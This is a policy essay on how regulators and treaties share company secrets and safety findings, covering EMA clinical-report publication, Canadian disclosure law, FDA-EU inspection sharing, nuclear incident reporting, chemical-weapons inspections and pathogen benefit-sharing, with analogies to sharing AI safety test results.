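The Court of Justice ruled on two lawsuits in January 2020. PTC Therapeutics had objected to the release of a clinical study report on Translarna, its medicine for a muscle-wasting disease, and MSD Animal Health to the release of toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. EMA had already blacked out some passages, but both companies argued that it should presume the entire reports to be confidential. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, who advised the court, had sided with the companies. Bore (2020) writes in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality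 of documents* that Hogan's opinion had surprised many observers.

The court rejected both appeals. It held that an EU agency may presume that a whole category of documents is confidential but never has to, and can always examine a document passage by passage instead. The press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), sets out what a company must then do to keep a passage secret:

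1. It must identify the passage.
2. It must explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data in it.
3. It must show how disclosure would be likely to harm its commercial interests "concretely and reasonably foreseeably". A general claim that someone might misuse the data is not enough.
4. It must do all this before the agency decides, because a court will judge the decision only on what the agency knew at the time.

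The companies lost largely because they had not taken these steps. PTC never told EMA which passages would do damage if disclosed, and witness statements submitted after the decision were too late. MSD had still not identified the passages when it reached the General Court. Under the rulings, the company has to give the explanation, but it is less clear which explanations would succeed. A company that pointed to a new laboratory method on a particular page might well have kept that page secret. Even a good explanation can fail, since Regulation 1049/2001 requires disclosure if there is an overriding public interest in it.

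The companies also argued that publication would interfere with later decisions on generic copies of their medicines. For several years after approval, EU law bars generic makers from relying on the original company's trials, and the companies wanted their reports kept secret for that period. The court replied that EMA had already made its decision on the original medicines and that decisions on generics are separate procedures.

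If an AI safety institute applied this test to the split-task flaw, the developer could not keep the whole file secret just by marking it "confidential". It could probably withhold the full set of transcripts by explaining how a competitor could train on them, but it probably could not withhold a table of success rates. But the test covers only commercial harm, so the institute would need a separate reason to withhold a short transcript that could help attackers. Examining each passage also takes time that an urgent warning may not allow.

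### Canada's route

In 2014, Canada passed Vanessa's Law, named after Vanessa Young, a teenager who died in 2000 after taking a stomach medicine. The law lets the health minister disclose a company's confidential information without its consent if a product may present a serious risk of injury. The minister may also give such information to people who work to protect public health, even when there is no emergency.

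Health Canada, which regulates medicines, at first used the second power only when the recipient agreed to keep the information secret. In 2015 it gave the researcher Nav Persaud a study report on a morning sickness drug after he signed a confidentiality agreement, according to The BMJ's *Precedent pushing practice* (2018). Doshi, who had worked on the Tamiflu review, asked for unpublished reports on several products but refused to sign a confidentiality agreement.

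Health Canada refused Doshi's request for the reports, and he went to court. In *Doshi v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2018), Justice Grammond of the Federal Court ordered their release. He found that Health Canada had acted unreasonably, partly because it had applied a blanket rule instead of using the discretion the law gave it.

The judgment does not necessarily threaten the confidentiality agreements that companies rely on when they share trade secrets. Doshi wanted to check published claims about medicines and tell doctors what he found, and having to stay silent would have defeated that purpose. A confidentiality agreement can be much less restrictive, like the one that let METR and Redwood Research publish their conclusions about the Hugging Face attack.

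In 2019 Canada replaced much of this case-by-case discretion with a general rule that clinical information in an application stops being confidential once Health Canada has made its decision. The rule doesn't cover information that the company didn't use to support its application, or descriptions of tests or methods that only the company uses. Health Canada publishes the rest. EMA plans to align Policy 0070 with the Canadian programme, according to Certara, a company that helps drug developers prepare their documents.

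The Canadian rule is quicker to apply than the European test because it settles most claims in advance. Its exception for test methods would work poorly for AI, because nobody can tell from a passed test whether a model is safe without knowing how hard the testers tried to make it misbehave.

### Did publication help rivals?

Drug companies argue that trials are expensive and that competitors can use a study report to learn which doses, patients and measurements worked, and to avoid repeating failures. A competitor might also submit the report to a regulator in a country that doesn't protect trial data. The companies say they will have less reason to pay for the next trial if competitors can get these benefits for free.

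Pharmaceutical companies made 336 of the 732 requests for documents that EMA received in 2025, and academics made 137. More than half of the pages that EMA released on request went to drug companies and consultants. These figures cover all kinds of documents, but they support the claim that openness helps rivals as well as independent researchers. They also suggest that drug companies get something in return for what they disclose, as the five AI developers would if they all had to disclose.

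The harm is harder to find. During the first year of publication under Policy 0070, by EMA's own count, only about 0.01% of some 1.3 million pages had passages blacked out for commercial reasons. That could mean that study reports contain few real secrets, or that EMA was strict. If EMA had often been wrong, one would expect companies to sue regularly and to describe their losses in detail. The European Medicines Agency lists just three suits by companies against disclosure that were under way in 2025:

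- Teva challenged the release of documents about scientific advice on an iron treatment. A judge refused to suspend the release in the meantime.
- Mylan tried to stop the release of a report on the safety of a medicine already on sale, and later dropped its case.
- Biohaven wanted EMA to delay a report on an application that the company had withdrawn, because proceedings over a patent were still going on.

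Biohaven made the most modest request, asking for a delay rather than permanent secrecy. An AI developer that has not yet applied for a patent on a mitigation could reasonably ask for a delay too, if it was short and users received a warning in the meantime.

The claim about research incentives remains unproven. Publication has not stopped companies and other sponsors from applying to run clinical trials in the EU. They submitted 2,844 new applications in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Key achievements in 2025*. But no one knows how many trials there would have been without publication. Drug companies also keep their patents and years of protection against generic copies after they publish. A developer that protects a mitigation only by keeping it secret would have more to lose.

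### The policy today

A lack of staff has disrupted publication more than lawsuits have. EMA suspended Policy 0070 in December 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It kept publishing data on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments during the pandemic, and in September 2023 it resumed publication for medicines with new active substances. By then it had a backlog of more than 1,800 older procedures, according to Fernandez Lopez's *Publication of legacy clinical data*.

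Since April 2025 the policy has also covered major new uses of existing medicines, as well as applications that EMA rejected or the company withdrew (Kirkegaard, 2025). That avoids the gap in the Cartagena Protocol's rule on withdrawn applications. Generic medicines remain outside the policy. Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data* points out that the policy also provides for publishing patient-level data, but EMA's figures for 2025 list only overviews, summaries and study reports. Europe therefore now publishes the kind of document that corrected the record on Tamiflu, but not yet the kind of patient-level data that revealed the harm in Study 329.

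The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied to all trials since January 2025, also requires companies to publish a study report within 30 days after a medicine is approved or its application is withdrawn, according to the law firm Bristows.

People still have to request documents that EMA hasn't published. EMA rarely refuses outright. In 2025 it granted 309 requests in full or in part and refused 14, ten of them on commercial grounds. But it had not yet started work on another 421.

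## How do governments share company secrets in confidence?

The European Medicines Agency publishes trial reports, but not the part of an application that explains how a company makes its medicine. Regulators in other countries often need that part, because a drug from a badly run factory can be dangerous even if its trials went well. They get it through a protected channel, in which governments or companies exchange secret information under binding limits on its use and disclosure. Working channels exist for medicines, nuclear power and chemical weapons. Governments also spent more than six years negotiating one for biological weapons, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

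### Factory secrets between drug regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts inspect the factories that make medicines. An inspection report that explains what went wrong on a production line usually reveals something about how the line works. The FDA counts even the brand of a machine as a trade secret if it is commercially valuable and directly related to production. US law forbids anyone to reveal a secret method or process that the FDA has learned through its regulatory powers, except to staff of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, or to a court.

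Until 1993, FDA rules treated a foreign regulator like any member of the public, according to four former FDA officials (Lumpkin, Hamburg and colleagues, *Science*, 2022). A rule adopted that year let FDA share confidential commercial information with foreign agencies that promised in writing to protect it (Federal Register, 1998). But FDA still generally needed a company's written permission to share its manufacturing secrets (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015), so it blacked them out.

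Redactions made drug inspection reports nearly useless to other regulators. The National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) explains that a regulator who can't see what an inspector found, or why it mattered, often has to repeat the inspection. Some of the redactions were unnecessary because the company had already given the second regulator the same information. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to rely on each other's factory inspections, but they never fully carried out the agreement.

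Congress changed the law in 2012. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, FDA can now give trade secrets to a foreign government on these conditions:

- The head of FDA certifies that the government has the legal authority to protect trade secrets and has shown that it can. No other official may make this decision.
- The government promises in writing not to disclose the information unless the company agrees or the United States declares a relevant public health emergency.
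- For inspection reports, the government must have the authority to get the same information itself, and may use it only for civil regulation.
- FDA can share other trade secrets only for an investigation, or to alert the government that one may be needed. It must have reasonable grounds to believe that a drug could cause serious harm or death.

The condition on inspection reports makes sharing easier for companies to accept, because the foreign regulator receives only information it could have demanded itself. Few governments could meet that condition for AI, because most have no power to demand test results from a foreign developer. The rule on dangerous drugs is a better model for safety warnings, because it doesn't require the recipient to have that power.

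The 2012 law also lets FDA refuse public requests for certain drug information that a foreign government supplied voluntarily under a written agreement. This special protection ends on a date set in the agreement, or after 36 months if the agreement doesn't set one. FDA may not use it to withhold information from Congress or to defy a court order.

### What the 2017 commitment allows

In August 2017, FDA, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the European Commission signed a new confidentiality commitment. EMA's *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections* (2017) says the commitment allows FDA to share full inspection reports for the first time. According to the text on FDA's website, the recipients are EMA and the Commission's health department, which may share the information with each other. National regulators, which carry out most of the EU's inspections, can see the trade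 secrets only after making their own arrangement with FDA. EMA and the Commission must tell FDA promptly when they pass any on.

The commitment has no penalty for a leak. The signatories warn that disclosure could "seriously jeopardize" further cooperation, but say they don't intend to create legal rights or obligations. A regulator that leaked a secret would risk losing access to later reports, which is a serious threat to an agency that relies on them so it can do fewer inspections. That doesn't help the company whose secret was leaked, which would have to seek damages under ordinary law.

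European law also limits what EMA can promise. If someone requests an FDA document, EMA can refuse only if an exception in the EU's access law, Regulation 1049/2001, covers it. EMA and the Commission promise to rely on those exceptions in good faith and, with some qualifications, to tell FDA if a court or parliament demands the information. Whether an American company's secret stays confidential therefore depends partly on how European judges interpret the law.

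The FDA also had to decide which national regulators could carry out inspections it could rely on. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the FDA approved them in stages between November 2017 and July 2019. Approvals for veterinary medicines took until May 2026.

The effort has made many inspections unnecessary. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* says that in fiscal year 2025 the agency accepted the results of 392 routine drug inspections by foreign regulators, 368 of them at sites in the EU. FDA staff made 199 routine inspections in the EU, including inspections of medical device factories. The agency accepted no foreign regulators' inspections of sites in China or India, where its own staff made 397. The commitment only partly explains the reduction, but regulators would find it hard to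 rely on reports they couldn't read in full.

Most countries can't use this channel. Lumpkin and colleagues write that by 2022, FDA shared trade secrets only with the EU and Britain, which had been part of the EU arrangement before it left the EU. FDA had sought confidentiality agreements mainly with countries that could offer useful information in return. During the COVID-19 pandemic, poorer countries got little from FDA's reviews of vaccines. EMA and the World Health Organization shared their assessments with African regulators while the assessments were still in progress. By March 2022, African countries had issued 277 initial authorisations for COVID-19 vaccines, and the vast majority relied on EMA's decisions.

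Requiring certification protects companies, but it excludes governments that lack the staff and laws to qualify. These governments are often the least able to test a product themselves. An AI treaty with the same requirement would probably keep the detailed evidence from many countries, so they would need a separate right to receive warnings.

### Learning from nuclear incidents

In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening but recovered in time. Nobody made sure that other plants learned from the incident. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted. Governments and companies then built systems to share such warnings.

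Article 19 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the treaty in this field, requires each country to take steps to ensure that operators report safety incidents to its regulator (Centre for International Law, *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 1994). The country must also ensure that important lessons reach regulators and operators elsewhere through existing mechanisms.

Article 27 leaves each country's own laws on confidential information in force, including those on trade secrets and national security. If a country marks information as protected, recipients must keep it confidential and use it only for the purpose it was shared for. Governments also review each other's safety reports at regular meetings, and those debates are confidential. Observers must accept these rules in writing before they attend, and the public gets a summary that all the governments have approved.

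The convention sets no penalty for leaks, and governments that disagree about its meaning must consult each other at a meeting. It also lets a country withhold anything its own law protects. A treaty on AI findings that copied Article 27 would protect the secrets governments shared, but would not require them to share any.

Countries share reports of individual nuclear incidents through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, runs it with the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD group of mostly rich countries. According to the IAEA, each participating country chooses the authorised users who submit reports and pass on what they learn. The OECD recommends that its members exchange incident information through the system "in accordance with their own rules", so national secrecy laws still apply. The public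 sees lessons grouped by type, such as human error or faulty equipment.

Nuclear plant operators also check one another's plants. In 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends teams of engineers from other companies to inspect a plant and talk to its staff. The detailed report goes to the operator rather than the public. The review is meant to help the plant improve, and WANO has no power to shut the plant down. If a visiting engineer leaked what they had seen, other operators would have a reason to keep that engineer's company out of their plants.

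### Does secrecy make operators more honest?

The US nuclear industry's own review body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, voluntarily gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its analyses of incidents on condition that the commission keep them confidential. When a campaign group asked to see them, a federal court sided with the commission in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), largely because companies that volunteer information may stop if the government publishes it. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented because she thought the court's new test gave too much weight to what companies choose to keep secret.

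Secrecy in that case kept less from the public than it might seem, because American operators must also report defined types of incident to the commission, which publishes those reports. The industry's frank analysis of an incident stays secret, but residents near a plant can still learn that the incident happened. Unplanned reactor shutdowns in the United States have fallen sharply since 1980. Frank reviews plausibly helped, although operators also faced stricter regulation and had a strong financial interest in keeping plants running.

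Confidential systems still miss incidents that operators hide altogether. In June 1999, control rods slipped out of place at Japan's Shika plant while the reactor was shut down, and an uncontrolled chain reaction ran for about 15 minutes. Hokuriku Electric, which ran the plant, concealed it until 2007. The Tokyo Electric Power Company then revealed that rods had slipped in a similar way at one of its Fukushima reactors in 1978. If it had shared this earlier, Hokuriku might have prevented the Shika accident.

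By 1999 Hokuriku could have told other operators about the accident in confidence, but managers reportedly feared that the news would delay a second reactor at the site. Restricting how other companies could use the information did not address that fear, and it would not address an AI developer's fear of liability either.

It is hard to tell how common such concealment is. According to IAEA/NEA summaries, countries submitted about 240 reports to the international system from 2012 to 2014 and 246 from 2015 to 2017. With roughly 450 reactors in operation, the later figure is about one report per reactor every five and a half years. The low rate doesn't prove that anyone hid incidents, because countries are asked to report only those with lessons for other plants. But in 2008 a group of experts who advise the IAEA warned that countries used the system unevenly and that similar incidents kept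 recurring.

When incident reports are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a drop in reports means an operator's plants have become safer or its staff have stopped reporting. The American approach is therefore safer than confidentiality alone, because the law requires a basic public report and operators can discuss the causes more freely in private.

### How chemical inspectors handle secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and allows international inspectors into private factories. Companies need to accept this because some ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses, for example in pesticides, plastics and inks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Its rules on secrecy are in the convention's Confidentiality Annex, which follows information from the moment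 the organisation asks for it:

1. OPCW asks for the minimum information that it needs to do its work.
2. The country supplying the information can mark it confidential. OPCW's head, the Director-General, can also treat it as confidential if disclosure could damage the country or the convention. Staff then assign it a level of sensitivity.
3. Staff see only what their jobs require. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. OPCW must give a country at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there.
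4. OPCW stores the information securely and, where possible, in a form that doesn't directly identify the factory. Plans and photographs that inspectors need for only one site can stay locked up there.
5. Other member governments receive countries' declarations and general reports on inspections, so that they can judge whether everyone is complying. They may use confidential information only for the purposes of the convention.
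6. OPCW may publish general information if its member governments have approved this. Otherwise it normally needs the consent of the country concerned.

If someone leaks information, the Director-General must investigate and can discipline staff. In a serious case, the Director-General can also waive an employee's immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission handles disputes between a country and OPCW. The organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company has nobody obvious to sue. A 1998 US law partly solved this by letting companies seek compensation from the US government, including for property taken through the actions of OPCW inspectors.

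OPCW has had to deal with attempted theft and leaks. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers whom it accused of trying to hack OPCW's wireless network from a nearby car park. In 2019 an internal engineering assessment about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, appeared online. Investigators concluded that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. Their supporters saw them as whistleblowers who had exposed the suppression of dissenting views, but OPCW rejected that description and stood by its findings.

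Both cases matter for AI, although neither mainly concerned company secrets. A central store of findings from every developer would attract spies, and employees may leak a document because they think the public should know what it says.

### Managed access inside a plant

A company may be unwilling to let inspectors see everything in its factory even if they promise to keep it secret. The convention deals with this through managed access, which lets inspectors check a plant while sensitive items stay covered. It sets out the methods in most detail for challenge inspections, which one country can demand if it suspects another of cheating. The inspected country can:

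- remove confidential papers from offices
- cover equipment and displays, and log off computers
- limit chemical analysis to whether banned or controlled chemicals, or the traces they leave, are present
- let inspectors choose at random which buildings, or which parts of a building, to enter
- in exceptional cases, allow only one inspector into a sensitive area

The country must then make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation. If inspectors suspect that a covered tank holds a weapon, for instance, the country might lift part of the cover or let them look in from a doorway. Without this duty, a country could use trade secrets as an excuse to hide anything.

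Inspectors can also set the software that analyses a sample to show only matches with a list of relevant chemicals. They learn whether the sample contains a nerve agent or its ingredients, but not the rest of the company's recipe. A comparable AI test would run on the developer's computers and give a foreign government the score without the weights or transcripts. The government would also need a way to confirm that the developer had run the test on the right model.

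The OPCW has inspected thousands of industrial sites, so companies and inspectors have plenty of experience with the basic rules. Challenge inspections are less proven, because no country had requested one by 2025. Governments have also used secrecy to restrict inspectors. When the United States joined the convention, it ruled out sending samples from its territory to foreign laboratories. That protects companies but makes it harder for the OPCW to get a second opinion on a suspicious result.

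### Why the biological protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added them. Countries would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and production sites. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites and investigated suspected violations.

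On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected both the draft protocol and the approach behind it. He said the protocol would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" without making it easier to tell whether countries were complying. The United States also worried that it could weaken controls on exports of dangerous materials and equipment.

The commercial concern was serious, because drug companies have more to lose from a sample than most chemical companies do. If an inspector takes a vial of the microbe that a company uses to make a medicine, a competitor who obtained it could grow more. The microbe may be the product of years of work, and the conditions in which the company grows it are also valuable. PhRMA, the American drug industry's main association, opposed routine visits but was more willing to accept investigations based on evidence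 of a violation.

Several governments tested whether inspectors could protect company secrets. Canada and the Netherlands held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant and reported on it in 1993, and Britain and Brazil reported on a joint practice visit in 1996. Countries that ran such trials generally concluded that managed access could protect commercial information and still let the visitors do useful work. For example, companies could show that their equipment suited their declared work without giving away their microbes.

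These trials weaken the claim that inspections must expose trade secrets, but they don't disprove it. The companies had agreed to take part, and the inspectors had no reason to steal from them. The governments that ran the trials also mostly supported visits. And a trial at an honest company doesn't test whether inspectors would catch cheating.

The objection about effectiveness was more about the science. A country can use the same fermenter to make a vaccine or a weapon, and it may be able to clean out the evidence before inspectors arrive. Chemical inspectors can look for nerve agents because these have almost no legitimate use, but many dangerous microbes are used in ordinary medical research. In 2001, Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, brought together American industry experts to assess the proposals. They thought inspectors would need more time and larger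 teams than the draft allowed.

To protect commercial secrets, the draft gave countries considerable control over what visitors could see. This reassured companies but also made it easier to hide a weapons programme. More intrusive visits might have caught more violations but would have put more secrets at risk.

National security was a separate obstacle, because American officials feared that visits to biodefence laboratories would show which diseases the country was least prepared for. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, including one to build a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment. Critics suspected that the rejection was partly meant to protect such work. Covering a company's equipment would not have solved this problem, since the government wanted to hide its own activities.

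Worries about confidential business information probably made the protocol easier to reject but weren't decisive by themselves. European governments with large drug industries supported it. Even if every company secret had been safe, the United States would have objected that the visits couldn't detect cheating and could expose its defences.

### What the working channels have in common

| Arrangement | Who may see the information | What they may use it for | What follows a leak |
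|---|---|---|---|
| US-EU medicines commitment | EMA and the Commission; national regulators with their own FDA arrangement | Civil regulation, for trade secrets from inspections | Risk of losing future access; no set penalty |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Governments, and observers who accept the rules | The purpose for which a country provided it | No set penalty; governments consult |
| WANO peer reviews | The review team and the plant's operator | Improving the plant's safety | Loss of trust among operators |
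| Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW staff who need it; member governments for some of it | Checking compliance | Investigation, discipline and possible loss of immunity |
| Draft biological protocol | Staff of the planned organisation; member governments for some of it | Checking compliance | Procedures similar to the chemical ones, never used |

The draft biological protocol had confidentiality rules similar to those for chemical weapons, so it did not fail for lack of them. The channels that worked had other advantages.

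Governments ask questions that can usually be answered without revealing the whole secret. A drug inspector needs to know whether a factory is clean and well run, and a chemical inspector needs to know whether certain substances are present. Biological inspectors had no equally simple test. AI findings vary in the same way, because success rates are much easier to separate from a developer's secrets than training methods are.

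The owners of the secrets also had reasons to cooperate. Drug companies face fewer duplicate inspections, and nuclear operators learn from accidents at other plants. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because members restrict trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. Its association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. Drug companies saw no comparable benefit in the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention.

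Trust grew in stages. The EU and the United States had exchanged less sensitive information about medicines since 2003, well before they began to share trade secrets. Governments and chemical companies held trial inspections during negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Negotiators on biological weapons also held trials, but these didn't persuade the government whose support mattered most.

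Recipients of confidential reports expect a penalty if they leak them. For drug regulators and nuclear operators, the main penalty is losing access to future reports. This deters them because they need a steady supply of reports and rarely gain from passing one to a competitor. The threat would be weaker between the United States and China, because one stolen training method could be worth more to a government than years of safety warnings.

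## What happens when sharing depends on a return?

Drug regulators and nuclear operators keep sharing reports partly because each member expects to receive useful ones in return. A country that shares a pathogen may not get a comparable return. A poor country may be the first to find a dangerous virus, while companies in richer countries own the vaccines developed from it. Since 2007, governments have argued over benefit-sharing, a duty on those who use shared material or information to give something back to those who supplied it. They agreed on terms for influenza in 2011 but are still negotiating terms for other diseases.

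### Indonesia's refusal

The World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated a network for sharing influenza viruses since 1952, according to *Navigating the policy landscape*. Countries sent samples, WHO chose the strains that seemed most likely to spread, and manufacturers made vaccines against them. The countries that supplied the viruses had no contract and no claim on the vaccines.

Around the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu. It had more human cases than any other country. It recorded 116 between July 2005 and December 2007, and 81% of those patients died (Hong, 2018, *Viral Sovereignty*).

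*Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) links Indonesia's decision to stop sharing virus samples to an Australian company that had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia gave to WHO. WHO also acknowledged that applicants had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia objected that companies got its viruses for free and sold back products it couldn't afford.

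There was too little vaccine for a fairer price to have been enough. According to Garrett and Fidler's *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (2007), manufacturers normally made 250 to 300 million doses a year, enough for fewer than one person in twenty, and most went to people in developed countries. In Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness in Global System* (2007), an Indonesian official complained of an "unfair mechanism" that guaranteed poor countries nothing.

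The US health secretary, Mike Leavitt, accused Indonesia of holding out for royalties. An adviser to Indonesia's health minister denied this in the Taipei Times (2008) and said that Indonesia wanted a system to make pandemic vaccines accessible to developing countries, for example through lower prices for poorer buyers or joint purchasing.

### Was Indonesia allowed to refuse?

The refusal put Indonesians at risk along with everyone else. Scientists need to check each new influenza virus for mutations that would let it spread easily between people, and they use samples to keep diagnostic tests accurate. Garrett and Fidler called the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous for global public health".

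The law was unclear. No treaty had set up the influenza network, so none obliged Indonesia to supply it with virus samples. Indonesia also relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises a country's sovereign rights over its biological resources and requires users to get its consent. Fidler thinks the convention was poorly suited to this case because governments wrote it to stop companies from profiting from plants and animals that local people had looked after, whereas H5N1 was an invading virus that everyone wanted to get rid of.

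The United States pointed instead to the International Health Regulations, WHO's treaty on reporting outbreaks, whose revised version took effect in June 2007. The regulations require countries to give WHO "public health information" about possible international emergencies. The United States argued that this included virus samples, without preconditions. Opponents argued that information means facts and knowledge, so a country could report an outbreak in full and still keep the virus. An AI treaty could run into the same dispute, because a duty to share "information" about an incident would not clearly give anyone access to the model that caused it.

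Fidler distinguishes between samples used to assess a risk and samples used to manage it. On his reading, the regulations required Indonesia to share viruses so that scientists could track the disease, but left governments free to bargain over vaccines. Indonesia had made sharing for either purpose depend on the same bargain.

Many governments sympathised with Indonesia anyway. *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), an account of Indonesia's position, claims that most developing countries supported it. Endang Rahayu Sedyaningsih, who co-wrote the paper, became health minister in 2009. Indonesia had resumed some sharing in September 2007, but in October 2009 she told reporters that it would not send more samples until a global mechanism was in place, according to the *Taipei Times* (2009).

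Indonesia's tactic worked, though it put everyone at some risk. In May 2007 WHO's member states asked its director-general to propose a fairer system, set up a vaccine stockpile and commission a report on influenza patents. Fidler notes that officials knew before the dispute that poor countries were short of vaccine, but the shortage became urgent only after the loss of the samples.

### The influenza framework of 2011

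In May 2011, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It covers influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, such as H5N1, but not seasonal flu. Countries agree to send samples to WHO's network promptly, and two standard contracts govern what happens to the samples after that.

One contract applies between laboratories inside the network. They agree that neither the sender nor the recipient should seek intellectual property rights on the viruses themselves. The sender also consents in advance to the network passing the viruses to outsiders that have signed the other contract with WHO.

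That other contract is for companies and other outside users. It doesn't stop a company from patenting the vaccine it develops. In return for the virus, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of these commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line
- reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine
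- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- license its technology and know-how to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- grant royalty-free licences to those manufacturers, or to WHO, which can pass them on

WHO's contracts give it a claim on roughly a tenth of future pandemic influenza vaccine, and it can negotiate the percentages within a range of 5% to 20%. A company that wants to protect its trade secrets can meet all its obligations in doses, without explaining how it makes the vaccine.

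Companies that use the network also owe WHO a combined $28 million a year, half of what the network cost to run in 2010. WHO spends most of this on helping countries detect and prepare for influenza and saves the rest for a pandemic. Companies had paid well over $200 million by the early 2020s.

The National Academies' *Countering the Pandemic Threat Through Global Coordination on Vaccines* (2022) concludes that the negotiations helped rebuild trust and that countries did share viruses in the years after the framework was adopted. But no influenza pandemic has begun since 2011, so nobody knows whether a manufacturer would deliver the promised tenth of its vaccine while its own government wanted every dose.

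The framework's contracts cover physical samples but not a virus's genetic sequence, and this gap has become more important with time. A laboratory that has the sequence can often build the virus, or part of it, without receiving a sample or signing a contract.

### What companies shared during COVID-19

The influenza framework did not cover the coronavirus, and anyone could use the virus's genetic sequence for free. Fletcher (2023) notes in *Pathogen Sharing* that the first COVID-19 vaccines went into production 66 days after a Chinese scientist posted the sequence online. That speed is a strong argument for open data. But the companies that used the sequence owed nothing in return, and rich countries bought most of the early doses.

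WHO tried to get companies to share their technology voluntarily. In May 2020 it opened the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP), proposed by Costa Rica, through which owners could license patents, data and know-how to manufacturers anywhere. Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, called the idea nonsense and dangerous. Spain's national research council granted the first licence, for an antibody test, in November 2021. The US National Institutes of Health licensed a group of early-stage technologies in 2022, and the University of Chile and Medigen, a Taiwanese vaccine maker, granted licences in 2023. The companies whose vaccines most countries were using never joined.

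Companies were more generous with pills than with vaccines. In late 2021 Merck and Pfizer licensed their COVID-19 antivirals to the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed body that passes licences on to makers of generic drugs. Each licence covered about 100 mostly poorer countries, and both firms kept the richer markets. An experienced generic manufacturer also needs much less help to copy a pill than a vaccine, so the companies could limit what they gave away.

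In 2021 WHO set up a hub in Cape Town to teach manufacturers in poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for part of a virus. Moderna would not share its trade secrets, so a South African company called Afrigen worked from published information, including the sequence of Moderna's vaccine. By February 2022 Afrigen had made a copy in the laboratory. But no vaccine from the hub was in use by May 2023, when WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over. The hub has since passed its methods to partners in other countries, which may help them in the next pandemic.

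### Were patents the bottleneck?

In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents, trade secrets and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. Its members agreed to much less in June 2022. Their decision let developing countries authorise production of patented COVID-19 vaccines for five years, and it lifted the usual requirement that a compulsory licence mainly serve the domestic market. It did not require any company to explain how to make a vaccine. In early 2024, the members gave up trying to extend the decision to tests and treatments. By then, no country had reported using it.

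The drug industry says this supports what it had argued all along, that patents were not holding back supply. Manufacturers were short of raw materials, equipment and trained staff, and governments made the shortages worse by restricting exports. India held back vaccine exports in 2021 when its own cases rose. Moderna's pledge not to enforce its patents brought no rival copy to market. Companies also signed hundreds of voluntary agreements with manufacturers they chose. By 2022 the problem was finding buyers. Aspen, a South African company with a licence to sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under its own name, received no orders.

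Supporters of the waiver reply that the decision came too late to be a test. Poor countries needed doses in early 2021, and a surplus a year later could not help people who had already died. They add that a company that controls the know-how can keep out competitors even if it gives up its patents. AstraZeneca's deal with the Serum Institute of India shows how quickly a vaccine can follow when the owner is willing to share. The companies announced it in June 2020, and India authorised the resulting vaccine in January 2021. The Serum Institute was already one of the world's largest vaccine makers, so few others could have matched that speed.

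Evidence from both sides suggests that, at least for vaccines, permission to use a patent did little good without instructions for making the product. Suspending patents alone probably would not have produced many more doses in 2021, as the industry argues, but that is a weak defence of secrecy, because the companies that held the patents also held the missing know-how.

### What the Pandemic Agreement promises

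Governments began negotiating a pandemic treaty during COVID-19 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The United States, which was leaving WHO, did not vote. Technology transfer was the last dispute to be settled, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). Some countries wanted it to be strictly voluntary, and others wanted stronger obligations.

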